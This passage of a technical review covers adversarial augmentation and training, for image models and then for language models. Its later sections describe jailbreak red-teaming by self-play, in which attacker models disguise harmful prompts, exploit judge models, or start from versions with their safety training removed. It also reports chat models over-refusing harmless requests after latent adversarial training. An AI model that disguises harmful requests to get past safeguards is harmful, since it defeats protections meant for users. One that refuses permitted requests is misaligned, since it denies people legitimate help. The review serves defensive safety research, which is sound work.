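3. Flatness of this kind gives a tighter limit on the error under a new distribution.

The limit in the third step has the form

$$\text{error on new data} \;<\; \text{loss on augmented data} + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Div} + \text{a term that shrinks with flatness}$$

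where $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how far the new distribution is from the training one. Augmentation does nothing to reduce this middle term, which can be very large. If a simple test can tell foggy photographs from clear ones with 95% accuracy on each kind, the term is at least 0.9, and the formula allows an error rate above 90%. The theory may still point in the right direction, but it guarantees very little for changes this obvious.

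Yoo and Yoon tested the idea by measuring how many augmented images stay very close to the original. None of their five augmentation methods is adversarial. StyleAug repaints images in random styles, and PACS tests whether a network trained on some styles, such as photographs and cartoons, works on another, such as sketches.

| Augmentation | Share of CIFAR-100 images within distance 0.5 of the original (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | PACS accuracy (%) |
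|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.1 | 69.4 | 79.8 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 42.6 | 69.3 | 82.1 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| PixMix | 0.12 | 35.1 | 61.5 | 79.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 64.4 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 70.9 | 75.5 | 83.7 |

The three methods that produce at least some nearby images all helped on CIFAR-100-C, and the other two hurt. DeepAugment partly fits this pattern, because it produces many more nearby images on ImageNet, where it helped most. But a larger share of nearby images does not bring a larger gain. PixMix produces far fewer than AugMix but did better on both corruption benchmarks, and StyleAug produces almost none but did best on PACS.

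It is also unclear whether DeepAugment helps on small images. Yoo and Yoon found that it raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 31.9%, but Calian and colleagues found that it lowered the error from 29.4% to 11.9%. The two groups used different networks, but a gap this large suggests that they also applied DeepAugment differently.

In this theory, the difficulty of the images doesn't matter, so an adversary should help only if its images still cover the surroundings of each original. AdversarialAugment partly fits this. With EDSR, which keeps its output close to the original, it helped against both corruptions and pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. With a compression network that distorts small images much more, the CIFAR-10-C error was 29.2%, about the same as without augmentation. But under $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 23.0% with the compression network and only 9.3%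 with EDSR, so closeness to the original can't be the whole explanation.

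## How does the idea carry over to language models?

In language models, an adversary can change the words of a training text, the vectors the model uses to represent those words, or the whole prompt. Learned word edits mostly help when the policy is trained to improve validation results rather than to increase the loss. Perturbing word vectors improves accuracy on ordinary text but protects inconsistently against attacks that replace actual words. The current method most similar to Adversarial AutoAugment trains an attacker and a defender language model together. This makes chat models noticeably harder to trick into harmful answers, though determined attackers still often succeed.

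### One sentence, two edits

A film review might read "I never found this film boring" and have the label "positive". Replacing "boring" with "dull" keeps the meaning, but replacing "never" with "often" reverses it and makes the label wrong. Both edits change one word out of six, so they are equally large when measured by the number of changed words. An adversary can darken a photograph by as little as it likes, but it can't make a word replacement arbitrarily small.

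Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and distances between embeddings carry some information about meaning. But replacing a word with one that has a nearby embedding can change the label, because words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, and these include opposites such as "good" and "bad". Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, considered it unclear how to build label-preserving word replacements without human checks.

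Researchers therefore restrain text edits with several rough limits at once. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defences under four of them:

- A separate network that turns sentences into vectors must give the original and the edited text a similarity of at least 0.84.
- The attacker may choose from at most 50 substitutes for each word.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in short news items, which average 44 words, and 10% in film reviews, which average 208.
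- The attacker may query the model at most 50 times per word of text.

The 30% limit permits both edits, since each changes only one word of the six-word review. Limiting substitutes to the 50 nearest words doesn't help much either, because Li and colleagues note that these are not necessarily synonyms. The remaining check, the similarity score, may stay high when five of the six words match.

### Policies that edit the text

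*Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (Maharana and Bansal, 2020) studies models that search a passage for the answer to a question. One of its alterations inserts a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about which country Normandy is in, the distractor places D-Day in Sri Lanka. Others paraphrase the question or the sentence that contains the answer. Another deletes that sentence and changes the label to "no answer".

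These alterations greatly lowered the F1 score of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones. RoBERTa's score fell from 81.2 to 65.5 with one distractor, to 45.3 with two, and to 31.6 with two distractors and a paraphrased question. A human annotator answered only 85.6% of a sample of 96 altered examples correctly, so some of the examples were probably flawed.

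Training on an even mixture of the alterations raised the score with two distractors from 45.3 to 79.4 but lowered the score on unaltered passages. Maharana and Bansal then searched for a better mixture. One search used an AutoAugment-style controller trained with REINFORCE. The other used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next mixture to try. The table gives F1 scores on test data for models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles:

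| Training data | SQuAD | NewsQA (news) | TriviaQA (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages only | 80.64 | 44.95 | 36.01 |
| Even mixture of alterations | 78.42 | 46.30 | 37.83 |
| AutoAugment-style search | 81.06 | 46.82 | 37.88 |
| Bayesian search | 80.88 | 48.95 | 40.99 |

The learned mixtures avoided the loss on SQuAD, and the one found by Bayesian search added four to five points on the two unfamiliar sources. That search needed about 100 training runs, while the other needed more than 1,000. Scores on questions translated from German, Russian and Turkish also rose by 1.5 to 2.2 points. However, each search for a new domain or language used performance on labelled development examples from that domain or language as its reward. The baseline used the same examples only to choose the best version of the model, so the comparison favours the searches.

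The search gets a high reward when the model does well on development data, as in AutoAugment, and no reward for raising the training loss. The method is therefore not a minimax game, even though the alterations are adversarial.

*What Makes Better Augmentation Strategies?* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2022) is the closest in this group to Adversarial AutoAugment. It trains an augmentation policy alongside a text classifier to produce texts that are "difficult but not too different". The policy gets a high reward for texts on which the classifier has low confidence, provided they remain similar in meaning to the originals. The garlic study combined hardness with a distance penalty in the same way. The method also gives difficult texts more weight once the classifier has learned to classify the originals confidently, so the hardest training comes later.

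Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier augmentation methods on text classification and on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The gains were largest when labelled texts were scarce or some classes were rare, and the learned policies also worked on other tasks and models. However, the rule depends on how well it measures similarity. Changing "never" to "often" would make a good classifier very unsure of the label "positive", so the rule would give this edit a high reward if its similarity measure missed the reversal in meaning.

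*Text AutoAugment* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this incentive by choosing the policy with the lowest validation loss, which counts against policies that reverse many labels. Its policies contain eight operations, such as swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words. Each operation has its own probability and may edit up to half of the words in a text. The method applies two randomly chosen operations to each text.

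Text AutoAugment raised the average accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 56.1% without augmentation to 64.9% across five datasets with 80 to 200 labelled training texts each. Translating texts into German and back reached 62.6%, and making random edits at a fixed low rate reached 61.2%. Random edits therefore achieved more than half of the gain, much as random policies did for images.

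### Perturbing word embeddings

An adversary that changes embeddings can use gradients, because embeddings are made of ordinary numbers. FreeLB adds a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings $X$ of a whole text and trains the model as follows:

1. The program starts from a small random $\delta$.
2. One pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and $\delta$.
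3. The program stores the gradient for the weights and moves $\delta$ one step towards higher loss, keeping it within a limit $\epsilon$.
4. After $K$ passes, the program averages the stored gradients and updates the weights once.

This approximately solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\Big]$$

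where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of changes within $\epsilon$ that $t$ steps can reach from the random start. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD trains only on the final change, whereas FreeLB trains on every change along the way. The name stands for "free large-batch", since the stored gradients cost almost nothing extra and act like a batch $K$ times as large. The $K$ passes still take about $K$ times as long as one.

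FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. With RoBERTa-large, the gains were bigger on small datasets. The score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement with 8,500 training sentences, rose from 67.6 to 71.1, while accuracy on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, rose from 90.2% to 90.6%. This is consistent with the method mainly reducing overfitting. The larger effective batch may also explain part of the gain, as the extra copies did in Adversarial AutoAugment.

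Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used a similar adversary but penalised any change in the model's output, whether or not the output is correct:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde x_i - x_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell_s\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i), f_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedded text, $\ell$ is the usual loss, and $\ell_s$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The second term needs no label, like the consistency penalty in AugMax. SMART also limits how much the model's predictions can change from one update to the next. Together, these two parts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

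Training on pixel attacks usually has the opposite effect on an image classifier's clean accuracy, with AdvProp as an exception.

### Does it stop real word substitutions?

Zhu and colleagues describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits words, because it can produce embeddings that no word has, although they did not set out to defend against attacks on actual text. This claim is true only if the limit $\epsilon$ is large enough. Replacing "boring" with "dull" changes one embedding to another word's, and that change may be much larger than a small $\epsilon$ allows.

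The tests by Li and colleagues support this objection. They used TextFooler, an attack that finds the words that matter most to a prediction and replaces them with similar ones until the prediction changes. They also tried a variant, FreeLB++, that removes the limit on $\delta$ and takes more steps. All the models in the table are based on BERT, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | News, clean | News, TextFooler | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, TextFooler |
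|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Examples from the attack itself | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 93.2 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

Training with embedding attacks improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, and larger changes to the embeddings helped more. But attacks still succeeded against the best model on about half the texts. FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB on news texts under a different attack, which uses BERT to propose replacements (41.8% against 43.9%). More steps helped only up to a point. In one experiment, clean accuracy peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack peaked at about 30.

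Robustness figures for text depend heavily on the test. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 49.9% for FreeLB under TextFooler on the same news dataset, compared with Li and colleagues' 31.6%. On three GLUE tasks, *Subspace Defense* (2024) reports accuracies between 8% and 28% for FreeLB under attack.

Some defences also look stronger than they may be. Three methods that train on synonyms were 11 to 16 points less accurate under TextFooler without the attacker's synonym list. One of them, SAFER, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text. Without the list, its accuracy under attack was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores but 78.6% when it took a majority vote. Li and colleagues explain that voting hides the small changes in confidence that guide the attacker. Voting may therefore make the model look more robust without adding much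 robustness, just as weak gradients can make an image classifier look robust to PGD.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

For chat models, the adversary can write an entire prompt. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around this by rephrasing or disguising them. The usual remedy is to collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them, and repeat. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains attack and defence at the same time. Its method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025.

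A single language model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt. The rewrite should make a harmful request harder to recognise as harmful, or make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. As the defender, the model answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

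The defender is rewarded when its answer is harmless, when it refuses a harmful prompt and when it helps with a harmless one. The attacker gets the opposite reward. Harmless prompts are essential because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping the seed prompt's intent, which serves the same purpose as preserving the label in data augmentation.

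If the attacker $A$ writes a prompt $q$, the defender $D$ gives an answer $a$, and $r$ is the defender's reward, the idealised game is

$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(q,a)\big] \qquad \text{with } q \text{ drawn from } A \text{ and } a \text{ from } D(q)$$

The reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by switching alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

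1. Suppose the defender answered some prompt unsafely. An attacker that always sent this prompt would bring the average reward down to −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other, so the average reward at equilibrium would also be −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would get at least 0, so the defender could gain by switching, and this was not an equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that a refusal is always safe and never gets a negative reward. "Safe" means whatever the judge accepts. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the proof guarantees only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. For a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends, a defender could meet this condition by giving an excellent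 answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half.

The actual training also rewards following a set format and rewriting faithfully. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as constraints on the players and conclude that the theorem still applies. But one constraint forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender in step 3. The proof would need another defender that always gives safe answers and meets the constraints, such as one that refuses only harmful requests.

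### What the joint training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from model families released in 2024. They used 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender received the rest unchanged. They trained the models with a variant of REINFORCE that normalises rewards separately for the two roles. To preserve conversational quality, they also trained each model on 30,000 ordinary examples with answers it had written before the safety training.

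In the table, attack success is the share of disguised harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark that got a harmful answer. Compliance is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered. The last column measures how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4o on general requests. All figures are percentages before and after training:

| Model | Attack success | Compliance | Preferred to GPT-4o |
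|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

Attack success rates fell by a third to a half in the four models that already had safety training. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 95%" is for plain harmful requests, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3% on one benchmark. The defence was weakest against attacks that a stronger model planned over several messages. Their success rate fell only from 88% to 80% against the 7-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 66% against the 14-billion-parameter model.

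The drawback was some over-refusal, meaning that the models refused more harmless requests. This problem was small for the Qwen models but serious for the Llama model that started without safety training. On a different set of harmless prompts, the other four models became slightly more willing to answer.

Over-refusal was much worse with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a chat model's internal activations, somewhat as FreeLB perturbs embeddings. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the Llama model went from answering 92.4% of the harmless prompts in that second set to answering 0.4%. A chat model's robustness to attacks means little unless the share of harmless prompts it answers is also reported.

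An ablation on Qwen2.5-14B gives some idea of how much the live attacker contributes. The first four columns give attack success on different benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Compliance | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only, fixed prompts | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
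| Self-play | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Self-play without the ordinary examples | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |

Training on fixed prompts provided more than half of the improvement. The live attacker accounts for 30% to 47% of the improvement on three benchmarks and none of it on DAN, a collection of user-shared attacks. Its share on those three benchmarks is similar to the adversary's 35% in the ImageNet ablation of Adversarial AutoAugment. The last row shows that self-play could make the model even safer, but the model's answers to general requests became much worse.

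### How this game differs from Adversarial AutoAugment

| | Adversarial AutoAugment | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary produces | image operations for the whole training set | a new prompt from each seed |
| The outcome depends on | the loss on the original label | the verdict of a judge model |
| The adversary's feedback | one average loss per policy per epoch | one reward per prompt |
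| What keeps examples valid | limits on magnitude | a bonus for keeping the seed's intent |
| The two players | separate networks | one network in two roles |

Training needs a judge because a prompt has no single correct answer to compare with. This creates a new way to fail, since both players can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues offer some good evidence that exploiting the judge doesn't explain their gains. When they trained with a different judge and tested with the original one, 8 of 11 safety measures improved further. Attacks also succeeded less often in tests scored by other judges.

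Both games suffer if the adversary settles on a few tactics. The exact adversary of Blaas and colleagues collapses onto a single policy. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic out of a list of 35. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender that keeps learning makes the attacker's most common tactic less rewarding, so the attacker has to try others. The attacker facing a fixed defender also kept the seed's intent only about 60% of the time, so many of its examples were the equivalent of mislabelled images.

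### Should the two sides be exact opposites?

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against both the zero-sum reward and the shared network. With a zero-sum reward, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. This is like turning an image plain grey. A shared network is a problem because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe.

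Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains two separate models, an attacker that rewrites seed prompts and a defender that responds to the rewrites. For a harmful seed, the attacker's reward depends on how fully the defender complies. For a harmless seed, it depends on how well the defender deflects the request. Gibberish would achieve neither result, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of prompt for the other. A judge compares two answers at a time because language models are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them consistently. Any rewrite that changes the seed's meaning automatically loses to one that preserves it.

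AdvGame also penalises each model for moving away from its starting point $\rho_{\text{ref}}$. If $R(x)$ is the attacker's average reward for prompt $x$ and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best attacker for a given seed is

$$\rho^*(x) \;\propto\; \rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

This is the entropy formula from the image game, with the original model's probability for each prompt in place of equal probabilities. The penalty gives the idealised game a single equilibrium and keeps the attacks readable. Paulus and colleagues report that the resulting defender is more helpful and more resistant to attack than the original model.

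Later methods differ in design. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps the zero-sum game and uses a single model for both roles, with a judge that scores harm from 1 to 5. *MAGIC* (2026) uses two models and freezes each while the other learns, although Paulus and colleagues consider alternating this way inefficient and potentially unstable.

A weak attacker is a common problem. Models with safety training often refuse to rewrite harmful prompts, so *MAGIC* first teaches the attacker to rewrite them, and AdvGame starts its Llama attacker from a version with the safety training removed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker on a curriculum before the game begins, because otherwise the defender dominates and has little to learn from.
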